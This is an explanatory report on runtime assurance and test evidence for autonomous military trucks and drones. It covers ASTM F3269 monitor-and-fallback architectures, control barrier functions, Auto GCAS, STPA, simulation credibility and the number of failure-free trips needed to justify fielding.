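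The standards body ASTM International published F3269, a standard practice for uncrewed aircraft, in 2017. The second edition, F3269-21, is titled *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM still listed it as active in 2026 and had published no later edition by June. It covers aircraft and may also suit aviation ground systems. It does not cover army trucks, but a team developing one can use its structure.

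### The parts, and which of them need high assurance

Suppose a learned planner drives the resupply truck along its cleared lane. The truck must stop before it reaches the uncleared ground beyond the far end. ASTM would call the planner a *complex function*, one that has not gone through accepted aviation assurance. The other four parts keep the truck within the boundary whatever the planner does.

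| Part | Job on the truck | High assurance? |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Plans the route and drives | No |
| Input manager | Rejects impossible readings and compares sensors | Yes |
| Safety monitor | Checks whether the truck can still stop in time | Yes |
| Switch | Passes on commands from exactly one source | Yes |
| Fallback controller | Brakes to a halt within the lane | Yes |

The input manager checks whether each reading is possible. A compass heading of 400 degrees, for example, must be wrong. The input manager also checks whether the readings agree with each other. If the wheels indicate 10 m/s but the satellite position has moved only 3 m in the past second, at least one sensor is wrong or the wheels are slipping.

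The monitor uses two limits. The truck must never cross the outer boundary, and the fallback controller takes over at the inner threshold. The strip between them gives the fallback controller room to work. If the controller brings the truck back inside the threshold, the monitor may return control to the planner. If it can't, it may still hold the truck safely in the strip. Runtime assurance has failed if the truck crosses the outer boundary.

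According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the four trusted parts need as much assurance as the complex function would have needed by itself. If a planning error could kill someone, engineers must verify the monitor and brakes to the standard for functions that can kill. Runtime assurance therefore keeps the same standard but applies it to, say, a few hundred lines of code instead of a network with millions of parameters. Engineers can also update the planner with less repeated verification. ASTM cautions designers against using runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function.

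The protection applies only where the system has both a monitor that can detect the problem and a fallback controller that can deal with it. ASTM calls this area the *coverage*. Suppose the truck's monitor works wherever the truck has a position fix, and the brakes can hold it on slopes of up to 15%. A steeper hill in the open would be outside the coverage because the brakes might not hold the truck, and so would a flat track under trees dense enough to block the position fix. ASTM requires designers to ensure that the runtime assurance system operates only within its coverage, so the team would have to close both routes to the truck or add another monitor or fallback controller.

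### Where the truck has to switch

If the monitor waits until the truck reaches the end of the lane, it is too late. ASTM requires designers to account for every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. For a truck that approaches the boundary at 10 m/s, the calculation is:

| Allowance | Dry ground | Mud |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time of 0.3 s | 3.0 m | 3.0 m |
| Travel between checks, ten times a second | 1.0 m | 1.0 m |
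| Error in measured position | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |
| Braking at 3 m/s² (dry) or 1.5 m/s² (mud) | 16.7 m | 33.3 m |
| Total | 22.7 m | 39.3 m |

The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 10² / (2 × 3) = 16.7 m on dry ground.

If an engineer sets the switch for dry ground and the truck then drives on mud, it can overrun the boundary by up to 16.7 m. In that worst case, it is still travelling at about 7 m/s when it crosses. Even if the position error is in the truck's favour and the monitor checks at exactly the right moment, the truck overruns by 11.7 m. The overrun in this example happens because the engineer assumed too much grip, since the monitor, the switch and the brakes all work as designed.

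The engineer could set the switch for mud all the time, but the truck would then lose 16.7 m of usable lane on dry days. Alternatively, the engineer could keep the 22.7 m threshold and limit the truck to 7.2 m/s when the ground is wet. The truck could also estimate grip from how its wheels respond to light braking, but the monitor would then rely on an estimate that might be wrong, and the ground ahead might be softer than the ground behind.

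The threshold can also change with speed. At 2 m/s on dry ground, the truck needs only 3.5 m, so a planner that slows down early enough can bring it close to the end of the lane without triggering the monitor. ASTM allows such moving thresholds but notes that they can be imprecise and may need an extra margin.

The sides of the lane leave much less room. A truck that points two degrees off the lane's direction drifts 0.72 m sideways in the 20.7 m it travels before it stops. If the fallback controller brakes without steering and the sideways position error can reach 0.4 m, the monitor must switch to the fallback when the truck appears to be 1.75 − 0.72 − 0.40 = 0.63 m off centre. The earlier proof for this sensor allowed offsets of up to 1.0 m in ordinary driving, so the monitor would often stop a truck that was in no danger. At 5 m/s, the drift is 0.22 m and the threshold rises to 1.13 m,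 which solves the problem if the 1.0 m limit still holds at that speed.

### Adjusting a command instead of replacing it

With a switch, the planner has full control until the truck reaches the threshold, and then the truck brakes hard. A *control barrier function* makes gentler corrections possible. It is a function h of the truck's state x that is positive inside the safe set, zero at the edge and negative outside. At each step, a filter takes the planner's command and finds the nearest command u that satisfies:

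ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γ h(x)

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and γ is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. When the truck is far from the edge of the safe set, h is large and is allowed to fall quickly, so the filter usually leaves the command unchanged. Near the edge, h is allowed to fall only slowly, and at the edge it cannot fall at all. A truck that starts in the safe set therefore stays there, which makes the set invariant.

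For the truck, h can be the distance d to the end of the lane, and u its speed. The distance falls at the rate u, so the inequality becomes −u ≥ −γd, or:

u ≤ γd

With γ at 0.3 per second, the filter allows 10 m/s until the truck is 33.3 m from the boundary, 6 m/s at 20 m and 1.5 m/s at 5 m. If the planner commands 4 m/s at 20 m, the filter leaves the command unchanged.

The truck's brakes limit the choice of γ. To follow this speed limit from 10 m/s, the truck must initially decelerate at γ × 10 m/s. A γ of 0.3 requires 3 m/s², the most the truck can manage on dry ground. With a γ of 0.5, the truck could keep its speed until 20 m from the boundary, but would then have to brake at 5 m/s². Because it can't brake that hard, it would break the inequality and the guarantee would fail. On mud, γ can be at most 0.15, so the truck must start to slow 66.7 m from the boundary.

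The filter also has to allow for measurement error. Suppose it receives an estimate x̂ that may be wrong by up to ε. It must then choose a command that satisfies the inequality for every state the truck might really be in:

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γ h(x), for every x within ε of x̂

For the truck, the worst case is that the boundary is 2 m closer than the measured distance d̂, so the rule becomes u ≤ γ(d̂ − 2). At a measured distance of 20 m, the speed limit drops from 6 m/s to 5.4 m/s. The engineer should also subtract the 3 m for reaction time and the 1 m between checks, as before.

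The filter should be one of the trusted parts, because a mistake in it could let a dangerous command through. It also needs a correct model of how each command affects h. A planner that doesn't account for the filter may keep commanding 10 m/s while the truck slowly approaches the boundary and stays there. The truck is safe there, but the load doesn't arrive until the planner or an operator finds another route.

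Barrier functions can also conflict. Suppose one limits the truck's speed near the end of the lane, while another keeps it moving fast enough to stay clear of the truck behind. If no speed satisfies both, the filter has no valid command to choose, so the designer must decide in advance which limit matters more.

### NASA's proofs

Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used a computer proof checker to prove the Simplex pattern safe in general. Their proof for a one-way switch has three conditions, which engineers must check for each machine:

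- The system starts in a safe state, either within the monitor's limit or where the fallback controller can take over.
- While the main software has control, the system stays safe until the next check, and if it has passed the monitor's limit by then, the fallback controller can still take over.
- From any such state, the fallback controller keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

The proof treats the main software as a black box, so engineers don't need to know how a learned planner works. They do need some limits on what it can do, such as a top speed, because no brakes could be guaranteed to stop a truck in time if its speed had no limit. On a real truck, a trusted speed limiter would have to enforce the top speed.

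One of the paper's examples concerns two drones that meet head-on, as they might while delivering packages between tall buildings. The fallback controller moves one drone sideways. The monitor must switch while the gap between them is still larger than:

D + 2V (τ + √(2D/A))

D is the required separation, V the top speed of each drone, τ the time between checks, and A the sideways acceleration. If D is 20 m, V is 10 m/s, τ is 0.1 s and A is 2 m/s², a drone needs about 4.5 seconds to move 20 m sideways. In that time, the two drones can close most of the 111 m that the formula requires. The proof assumes that the other drone keeps flying straight, so it no longer applies if that drone dodges to the same side.

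In another example, a fixed-wing aircraft has to stay inside a circular area. The aircraft can't stop, so the fallback controller turns it round and flies it back to the centre. The ring in which it turns must be as wide as the distance the aircraft covers between checks plus twice its turning radius. An aircraft that flies at 20 m/s, turns with a radius of 100 m and has its position checked once a second needs a ring 220 m wide, compared with 22.7 m for the truck on dry ground.

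In a third example, one drone follows another and must not get too close. In the printed formula, the switching distance decreases as the time between checks increases. It should increase, because the drone may close in for longer before it slows. The error is presumably a misprint, but an engineer who copied the formula would switch too late. The computer-checked proof would not protect them, because it covers only the exact formula that was checked.

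### Aircraft that avoid the ground by themselves

The best evidence from service comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter. The system predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover immediately, compares it with a terrain map, and takes control only when a crash is imminent. It then rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up, and returns control to the pilot once the flight path is clear of the ground. In ASTM's account of such systems, the pilot is the unassured function, because even a licensed pilot may become disoriented or lose consciousness.

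AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, though the page is undated and the total may have risen. An earlier AFRL count was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. Counting a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, and in some cases that is hard to doubt. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes one in which a pilot from an allied country lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre, and the system rolled the F-16 upright.

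AFRL also states that flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities, and that the system can prevent 98% of these. If both figures are right, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. Unlike the recorded saves, the 98% is a developer's estimate of what the system can do.

The official totals don't include *nuisance activations*, in which the system takes over when the aircraft is in no danger, so they show only the system's benefit. Nuisance activations could far outnumber saves because real emergencies are rare. By about 2020, more than 600 U.S. Air Force F-16s had the system, according to Defence Blog. If 600 aircraft each flew 200 hours a year for six years, 10 saves would be one per 72,000 flight hours. Even one nuisance activation per 1,000 hours would then mean 72 for every save. Pilots can override the system, and they would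 probably do so habitually if it interrupted them that often.

The system reached the F-35 in 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will fit it to its Super Hornet and Growler jets. The Air Force is also testing limits on software that flies an aircraft. According to DefenseScoop (2026), it installed another organisation's autonomous agent on the X-62 test aircraft to evaluate updated safety constraints, which are meant to keep such software within limits the operator sets.

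### Several monitors at once

NASA researchers adapted ground-collision avoidance to other aircraft, including small drones, and then added more protections. Hook and Skoog's *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* describes the resulting Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture, which has separate monitors for the ground, other aircraft, airspace boundaries and emergency landings. Several simple monitors are easier to verify than one large one, but they can recommend conflicting manoeuvres.

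Each monitor therefore recommends a manoeuvre and reports the consequence of not following it. A component called the "moral compass" selects the manoeuvre that avoids the worst consequence, using rules about when safety outranks the mission and when human life outranks the aircraft. Suppose a cargo drone loses its engine near the edge of its permitted area. The boundary monitor recommends turning back over a village, and the landing monitor recommends an empty field just outside the boundary. The drone should land in the field, because crossing the boundary is less serious than hitting someone.

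The architecture also has a second switch for when sensor data deteriorate, so that the safety monitors can still work in an emergency. Hook and Skoog's test aircraft was a 115-pound drone with a 27-pound payload, close in size to some military cargo drones. Their slides describe the design but give no intervention or failure rates.

### What carries over to trucks and cargo drones

The structure transfers well from aircraft to trucks. A monitor can take control from a disoriented pilot who is flying towards a hill, or from a truck's planner that is driving towards a minefield, without having to identify the cause. Both monitors also calculate the last safe moment to take control in a similar way.

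The record of saves is harder to transfer. Engineers can map hills years in advance, but the edge of a cleared lane may change overnight. A fighter can nearly always escape danger by climbing, while stopping a truck can be dangerous in itself. A pilot who regains consciousness can also see the hill and fly away from it, whereas a planner may repeat its mistake when it gets control back.

False alarms cause a different kind of harm. If a truck's monitor checks ten times a second and wrongly triggers on one check in a million, it will stop the truck about once every 28 hours of driving. In a convoy of ten such trucks, one will stop about every 2.8 hours, and every truck behind it will have to wait. A needless stop on an exposed road could get people killed, while one on a base causes a delay of a few minutes.

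Designers can sacrifice an unarmed vehicle when nobody is aboard. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German feasibility study of low-altitude cargo drones in which the monitor ends the flight if the drone crosses its boundary, to keep it from flying over a populated area. A fighter with a pilot aboard could not use this fallback. In military use, planners would also have to consider who might recover the cargo.

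### When the monitor uses the same faulty sensor

If the planner and the monitor use the same satellite receiver, one false signal can give both the wrong position. An opponent could shift the truck's measured position 0.1 m away from the boundary every second without any single reading looking impossible. The error would reach the 2 m allowance after 20 seconds, and after 100 seconds the truck would be 10 m closer to the boundary than the monitor calculates.

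A safety system can also fail when it shares a computer with the system it protects. After a Taiwanese F-16V without the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) crashed in January 2026, people asked whether it would have saved the pilot. A former F-16 instructor warned against blaming its absence, because Auto GCAS takes its data from the mission computer and could not have acted if that computer had failed, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026). The air force has said that a computer failure could have caused the crash, according to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026).

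Designers use monitors that rely on different sensors. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a taxiing aircraft in which a neural network finds the centre line from camera images. Three monitors check the aircraft's distance from the line, using satellite data, conventional image processing and an inertial sensor. To test the monitors, Cofer's team deliberately trained the network badly, using only morning images, and then had it steer at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

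The three monitors partly depend on one another. The inertial monitor takes its starting position from one of the other two, and the image-processing monitor resets the satellite position, so an error in one can pass to another. The system also follows whichever monitor reports the highest confidence. A false satellite signal can be strong and steady, so the monitor that uses it might report high confidence in a wrong position. For a truck in a mined lane, acting on the monitor that places the truck closest to the boundary would be safer, but the truck would make more unnecessary stops.

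Cofer's design reduces needless stops by adding a command to slow down. Lower speed shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. If the resupply truck slows from 10 m/s to 5 m/s on dry ground, it needs 8.2 m to stop instead of 22.7 m, so it can keep moving while the monitor gets a better reading.

### Boundaries that are hard to define

A simple program can calculate a truck's distance to the end of a lane, because the end is a line on a map. The rule "do not hit anyone" is much harder to monitor, because the monitor has to detect people. If it uses a neural network for this, engineers face the same problem verifying the monitor as they did verifying the learned component. Cofer raises the open question of whether designers can always make the monitor and the fallback controller easier to verify than the learned component.

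One response is to monitor a simpler, stricter condition, such as whether anything solid is within the truck's stopping distance. A laser scanner can measure this without identifying the object. Engineers can verify such a monitor more easily, and it will also stop the truck for a person in unfamiliar clothing. But it will stop for tall grass and low branches too, and it may not detect someone lying in a rut. The rule may be acceptable in a swept lane with bare ground, but on an overgrown jungle track it would stop the truck so often that the truck would hardly move.

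A monitor can't enforce an instruction such as "avoid drawing attention", so planners have to account for it before departure by choosing a suitable route and time.

### Repeated switching

A threshold that changes with speed can make the truck lurch. Suppose the fallback controller starts to brake 22.7 m from the boundary. By the time the truck has slowed to 2 m/s, it may have 3.7 m left, which is more than the 3.5 m threshold at that speed. If the monitor returns control at once, the planner accelerates and the monitor has to intervene again.

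Each intervention wears the brakes and is another chance for something to go wrong. If the fallback controller fails once in 1,000 interventions, the chance of at least one failure in 100 independent interventions is almost 10%.

ASTM advises designers to prevent frequent switching. A minimum dwell time helps, as does making the condition for returning control stricter than the one for taking it away. Slagel and colleagues extended their proof to systems that return control, using a separate condition for the return. The truck's monitor could return control only when the truck has stopped and the planner's new route leads away from the boundary. After three interventions on one trip, it could withhold control from the planner until an operator has looked at the problem.

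### When there is no safe fallback

Runtime assurance relies on a safe action always being available. A loaded drone with a failing battery over a crowded town may have none, since it can't hover for long, fly home, or land without endangering people below. Even if the monitor detects the problem, it may have no safe action to switch to.

ASTM requires the fallback controller's output to be available at the moment of the switch. If there is more than one fallback controller, it also requires a priority scheme. For example, a drone might first try to reach a prepared landing site, then an empty field, and descend by parachute if it can reach neither. A parachute descent isn't safe, but it may do less harm than an uncontrolled crash.

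ASTM also allows a person to act as the fallback controller, but this works only if there is time. If a remote operator takes five seconds to understand the situation and react, a truck moving at 10 m/s travels 50 m before it begins to brake. It is therefore better for the truck to stop by itself and for the operator to decide what it should do next.

The remaining option is to keep the system out of places where it has no safe fallback. A planner can route the drone so that it always has a landing site within reach. If each site serves an area 2 km in radius, the planner needs sites no more than 4 km apart along a straight route, and somebody has to confirm that each is still empty. In a contested area, there may not be enough usable sites. The commander then has to send the load another way or accept that runtime assurance offers no protection for part of the flight.

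## How do tests and other evidence justify fielding a system?

Someone must still decide whether a truck with a monitor and good brakes is fit to carry supplies down a mined lane. A proof applies only to a model of the truck, a simulation includes only what its programmers put into it, and a field trial covers only the few days on which it took place. Methods that cover many situations simplify them, and the most realistic tests cost too much to repeat often. The Department of Defense therefore advises test teams to combine several kinds of evidence.

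### Deciding what to test

Testers can't try everything, so they first need to know which situations are dangerous. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) is a way of finding out that treats an accident as a failure of control, whether or not any part has broken. It has four steps, shown here for the resupply truck:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the conditions that lead to them. A mine could kill someone if the truck leaves the cleared lane.
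2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and what information comes back. An operator gives the planner a destination, the planner drives, the monitor can apply the brakes, and the sensors report to all of them.
3. List the commands that could be unsafe.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about.

In the third step, analysts ask the same four questions about every command. For the monitor's command to brake, they might write:

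| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| It is missing | The truck nears the edge and the monitor doesn't brake |
| It causes harm | The monitor stops the truck on a road under fire |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The monitor brakes at the dry-ground distance on mud |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The monitor releases the brakes on a slope before the planner has control |

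The last step might show that the monitor releases the brakes whenever the wheels stop turning, because its designer assumed that the planner would then hold the truck still. Every part would be working as designed, as with Alice, whose braking tilted its laser scanners.

The Department of Defense reports a 2023 case study in which a team applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, but the team found 50 safety-critical issues that these had missed and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. For example, it was sometimes unclear how control should pass between the person and the software, and the manoeuvre for handing control back might have been unsafe. The count doesn't show how many of these issues would have caused an accident, or whether another method would have found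 them too. STPA's results also depend heavily on the experts who take part, and the method doesn't estimate probabilities.

### From simulation to the field

Testing usually starts with single components, such as the camera and the neural network that finds people in its images. Testers then run all of the truck's software in simulation, where it can complete thousands of trips overnight and nobody gets hurt when it fails.

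In the next stage, *hardware in the loop*, testers connect the truck's real computer, and perhaps its real steering and brakes, to simulated surroundings. This shows whether the computer makes decisions in time. A planner that needs 0.05 s on an office computer might need 0.4 s on the truck's own, and at 10 m/s the truck would travel another 3.5 m before it reacted. Drone developers work in a similar order. According to *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025), simulators for PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, can run either the software alone or the real hardware before anyone risks an aircraft.

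The truck then drives on a closed track with real mud and dummies that step into its path, while the testers control what happens. They can also add simulated elements, for example by sending the truck false reports of a jammer or other vehicles. Finally, soldiers use the truck in an exercise, where they have their own orders, get tired and make mistakes.

Each stage of testing should help the team choose the tests for the next. If the simulated truck always gets through on gravel and always sticks in deep mud, the team will learn little from field tests on either surface, so it should try shallow mud. When the field results differ from the simulated ones, the Department of Defense advises the team to repair the simulation and rerun the earlier tests.

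### Making the truck fail

A test with injected noise can check a proof. In the simple model of the truck, its offset can reach the size of the position error plus 0.6 m, so on the worst permitted slope an error of 1.15 m should just take the truck to the edge of the lane. Testers can paint a lane on a closed track and gradually increase the error they add to the position signal. If the truck crosses the line when the error is only 0.9 m, the model omits something that affects the offset.

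Testers can also inject faults, such as freezing the camera image, delaying a message or filling the computer's memory, then check that the truck detects the fault and enters the right safe mode. An opponent would probably jam the satellite signal and the radio together, so testers should jam both at once.

*Designed experiments* help them choose combinations of conditions. Suppose they want to vary surface, light and load. Testing every combination takes eight runs, but four can cover every pair of conditions:

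| Run | Surface | Light | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | Empty |
| 2 | Dry | Night | Full |
| 3 | Wet | Day | Full |
| 4 | Wet | Night | Empty |

With ten such factors there are 1,024 combinations, yet six runs can cover every pair of settings. But a truck that fails only with a full load on wet ground at night would pass all four runs in the table. Testers also need to repeat each run, because a truck that slides on one wet run in five will probably complete any single wet run without sliding.

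An automated search concentrates testing on scenarios where the machine comes close to failing. The program changes a scenario slightly, keeps the changes that bring the machine closer to failure (measured by a margin score, for example), and repeats. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) describes a competition, first held in 2024, between programs that search for failures in PX4's obstacle-avoidance software. The programs place box-shaped obstacles in an area of 70 by 40 m and score points for how close the drone comes to a box and for how much their tests differ from one another. The points for variety discourage programs from submitting the same near-collision many times with the boxes moved slightly.

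One entry, described in *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025), saves time by trying each layout in a rough simulator first. A detailed simulation can take several minutes. The rough one uses the same route-planning method and is about ten times faster. The rules count a flight as dangerous if the drone comes within 1.5 m of an obstacle. The program may discard some layouts that the detailed simulator would have shown to be dangerous, but it can try many more. Such a search can't provide a failure rate, because the program deliberately looks for dangerous layouts.

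Testers can stress the perception network by adding increasing amounts of dust, blur or darkness to recorded images that the developers haven't used for training. Suppose the network finds 99% of people in clear images, 97% in light dust and 70% in heavy dust. The team would first have to check the network on some recordings of real dust, which may affect it differently from artificial dust. It could then keep the truck at the depot in heavy dust.

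Testers should also look at sequences of images, because misses in successive images may not be independent. If the network misses a person in one image out of ten and the misses are independent, the chance of missing that person in ten successive images is 1 in 10 billion, but a splash of mud on the lens could hide the person in all ten.

### A search in 11,160 flights

In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) searched for faults in a search-and-rescue drone system that their own research group had been building for eight years. Its software has two layers, each with its own modes. One layer runs the mission and the other, PX4, flies the aircraft. A pilot on the ground can override the mission.

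The team's program waited until a simulated drone reached a chosen state, such as take-off, and then sent it a command after a random delay. It could also add disturbances such as GPS noise, wind and compass interference. The 11,160 tests took 248 hours, and 77 failed. The team sorted the failures into 11 cases and reviewed them with the system's lead software architect. Eight were real faults, and the other three were false alarms caused by mistakes in the rules for judging whether a drone had passed.

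In one case, the drone ignored a pilot's command to take control during take-off. The team repeated this test 20 times for each range of delays before the command. The drone ignored every command sent within the first second and 65% of those sent between one and five seconds, but later commands always worked. The drone accepted the command only after changing from one take-off mode to another, which its developers hadn't known. A test with a single fixed delay could easily have missed the fault. In another case, GPS noise made the drone switch back and forth between landing and taking off.

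Over 18 months, the system's developers had found only one of the eight faults, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights. This is good evidence that a search for badly timed commands can find faults that ordinary testing misses. But the evidence comes from a single system, and the researchers relied partly on the architect's knowledge to decide which faults the developers had already found.

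### When is a simulation credible?

Chambers and colleagues then tried to reproduce six of the eight faults with a real six-rotor drone and succeeded with four. In one of these flights, the drone switched repeatedly between two modes and nearly crashed before the pilot rescued it. The two faults they could not reproduce both involved a *geofence* (a virtual boundary). The real drone obeyed commands that the simulated one had ignored or obeyed too late. The real geofence also behaved inconsistently and often triggered earlier than expected.

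In those two cases the simulator was too pessimistic, which wastes time but doesn't endanger anyone. The comparison can't show how often the simulator was too optimistic, because the team field-tested only the cases that the simulated drone had failed. To find out, the team would also have to fly a sample of the tests that the simulated drone had passed.

In other comparisons, the simulations were too optimistic. Gunter and colleagues' cruise-control model underestimated how much a slowdown would grow along a convoy, and Rainey and colleagues' detector flagged far more real radar images as unfamiliar than simulated ones.

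A simulation is therefore credible only for particular questions, and testers have to compare it with field data on each one. The Department of Defense recommends comparing the spread as well as the average. Suppose simulated and real trucks both stop in 16.7 m on average, but the standard deviation is 0.2 m in simulation and 1.5 m on the track. If the distances follow a bell curve, about one real stop in 40 is longer than 19.6 m, while the simulator almost never produces one above 17.3 m. A team that checked only the averages would set the monitor to trigger too late.

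The department also advises testers to run the system's actual software in the simulation where they can, and to use government-owned simulators so that the developer's interests don't influence the results. Software designed for real time may behave unrealistically when the simulation runs faster than real time.

According to the department, fast simulation can examine a system over trillions of scenarios, but all of those scenarios share the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator gives mud too much grip, for example, simulated trucks will stop too easily on mud no matter how many scenarios are run.

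### How many trips without a failure?

Real trips avoid this problem, but the team needs a great many of them. Suppose the truck fails on a fraction p of its trips. If the trips are independent, the chance that it completes n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper limit on p, the team solves:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the limit is close to 3/n. After 100 trips without a failure, the limit is about 3%. To show that the truck fails on fewer than 1 trip in 1,000, the team needs 2,995 trips without a failure. If each trip is 10 km at 10 m/s, that takes 832 hours of driving, or 104 eight-hour days for one truck.

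This means that a truck which fails on 1 trip in 1,000, or more often, has at most a 5% chance of passing, not that a truck which passes has a 95% chance of being good enough. Good trucks often fail the test. A truck that fails on only 1 trip in 2,000 has a 22% chance of completing all 2,995 trips without a failure, and one that fails on only 1 in 10,000 has a 74% chance.

The team could allow one failure, but would then need about 4,740 trips. It has to choose the rule before testing, because a team that keeps driving until the figures look good will pass too many bad trucks.

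A monitor can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose the army will accept only 1 trip in 10,000 on which the truck leaves its lane. Showing this directly takes 29,956 trips, but the team could instead show that the planner heads for the edge on fewer than 1 trip in 100 and that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 100 of those errors. Each part takes 299 trials without a failure, so 598 trials would replace almost 30,000 trips, with at least 90% confidence in both results together. The Department of Defense likewise accepts weaker evidence about the main software when a system has a validated monitor. Multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 10,000, but this is valid only if the monitor works as well during the planner's real errors as it did in the trials. If a false satellite signal misled both the planner and the monitor, the true risk would be much higher.

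### Why the field breaks the assumptions

The calculation assumes that trips are independent and that they represent the conditions of later use. In the field, neither is usually true.

Suppose the team drives its 2,995 trips in 30 days, about 100 a day, and sees no failures, but the truck's failures depend entirely on the weather, so that on a bad day every trip fails. The team then has only 30 independent tests, one for each day. The upper limit is about 9.5% of days, almost a hundred times the 0.1% it hoped to report. Real trips are seldom linked this closely, but those on the same day share their weather, road surface and test crew. Using ten trucks to finish the campaign in 11 days would make the problem worse, because the team would see only 11 days of weather.

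Suppose all 2,995 test trips were on gravel, but a tenth of the trips in service will be on wet clay. If the truck fails on 1 clay trip in 20, clay alone will cause failures on 1 trip in 200 overall, and the team could not have learned this from the tests. Learned components add to this risk because they can be sensitive to small changes in input, which the Department of Defense lists among the reasons testers can't easily generalise from particular tests. Ordinary trips also don't show how the truck will perform when an opponent deliberately interferes with it.

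The team can reduce the problem by spreading its trips over many days and sites, and by reporting each condition separately. With 300 trips on clay and no failures, it could claim a limit of 1 in 100 there. That is much weaker than 1 in 1,000, but a commander planning a route over clay needs the clay figure.

### What survives a software update?

An update can invalidate the results of all 2,995 trips, because the truck no longer runs the software that was tested. If each version needs 104 days of driving and developers release a new one every month, they will replace each version before they finish testing it.

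*Code isolation* can keep some of the old evidence valid. Engineers separate safety-critical software, such as the braking function, from the rest, so that changing one part can't affect the other. The Department of Defense accepts limited testing for changes to the non-critical part. For example, a new layout for the operator's screen shouldn't require another 2,995 trips, as long as the screen can't slow down the computer that steers the truck.

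An update to the planner is harder to judge. The evidence for the monitor and the brakes remains valid if their code, sensors and timing are unchanged and a trusted limiter still enforces the top speed they assume. The 299 trips showed how rarely the old planner steered toward the edge, so they no longer count as evidence once the planner changes. Retraining the perception network may change all its weights, so the team has to measure the position error again before relying on the proof.

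Replaying old recordings through the new software is a quick first check. It shows whether the new network misses people the old one found, but not what the camera would have recorded if the new software had steered the truck differently.

The department also recommends Bayesian statistics, which let a team use earlier results as a starting point. A team might decide that 2,995 trips with the old version count as 300 with the new one, and drive only 2,695 more. The weakness is that someone has to choose the 300, and the people who want to field the truck will be tempted to choose a larger number.

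### An assurance case for the truck

An assurance case links all this evidence to a single claim. For the truck, the claim might be: "On dry ground, in daylight, at up to 5 m/s and with a genuine, unjammed satellite signal, the truck leaves its 6 m lane on fewer than 1 trip in 1,000." A very short case for it would look like this:

| Part of the argument | Evidence | Unresolved doubt |
|---|---|---|
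| Requirement: no part of the truck crosses the edge of the lane | Lane survey; independent position equipment on the test truck | The edge may have moved since the survey |
| Proof: the truck's centre stays within 1.0 m of the middle | The calculation; measurements of position error (up to 0.4 m) and sideways push (up to 0.3 m/s) | The equation leaves out the truck's heading |
| Monitor: the truck brakes if its measured offset reaches 1.13 m | Verified code; 299 forced errors, all of which ended inside the lane | The monitor and the planner share a satellite receiver |
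| Tests: the truck stays in its lane | 2,995 trips without a failure | All the trips took place at one site in one dry month |

The Department of Defense calls the entries in the last column *defeaters*, meaning challenges that could undermine the claim. The team can answer a defeater with a better design, more evidence or a narrower claim.

The doubt about heading is serious. The monitor's threshold of 1.13 m allows the truck's centre to get up to 1.75 m from the middle of the lane before it stops. But if a 10 m truck points two degrees off the lane, one of its corners crosses the edge when its centre is only 1.58 m from the middle. The threshold would therefore have to be 0.96 m, which is less than the 1.0 m that the proof permits, so the truck would again make needless stops. At 4 m/s, the truck needs less room to stop and the threshold can rise to 1.03 m. The team could lower the speed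 in the claim, show that the heading error never exceeds two degrees, and redo the proof with the heading included.

The engineers who chose the threshold and those who calculated the corner positions could each have done their work correctly. The mistake appears only when someone looks at the two numbers together, and the main benefit of writing the argument down is that it leads someone to do so.

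The other doubts are harder to resolve. The army can survey the lane again each morning, and use the truck only in dry months until it has tested it in wet ones. Checking the satellite position against wheel turns might still miss a fake signal that shifts the position slowly. The claim avoids this problem by openly assuming that the signal is genuine, which leaves the commander to judge whether a nearby opponent can fake one.

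The department acknowledges that overall confidence in such a case is hard to calculate. Adding up the doubts in the table would require a probability for each, and nobody has measured how often a lane edge moves. Showing the doubts to the person who approves the truck is better than hiding them in a single figure.

### Approving one task at a time

Such a narrow claim suits *task-based certification*, in which an army approves a system for one task and adds more tasks as evidence accumulates. The Department of Defense compares this to how people gain qualifications as they train. The truck might first carry loads around a base at walking pace, then drive down a cleared lane by day, then at night, and later join a convoy.

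The amount of evidence required can depend on how much harm a failure would do. On the base, where most failures would be needless stops, the army might accept a failure on 1 trip in 100 and ask for 299 trips without one. It could require 2,995 for the mined lane. Soldiers would then get a useful truck much sooner than if they had to wait for one that could do everything. The department also suggests using the standards for human operators as a baseline, where suitable standards exist.

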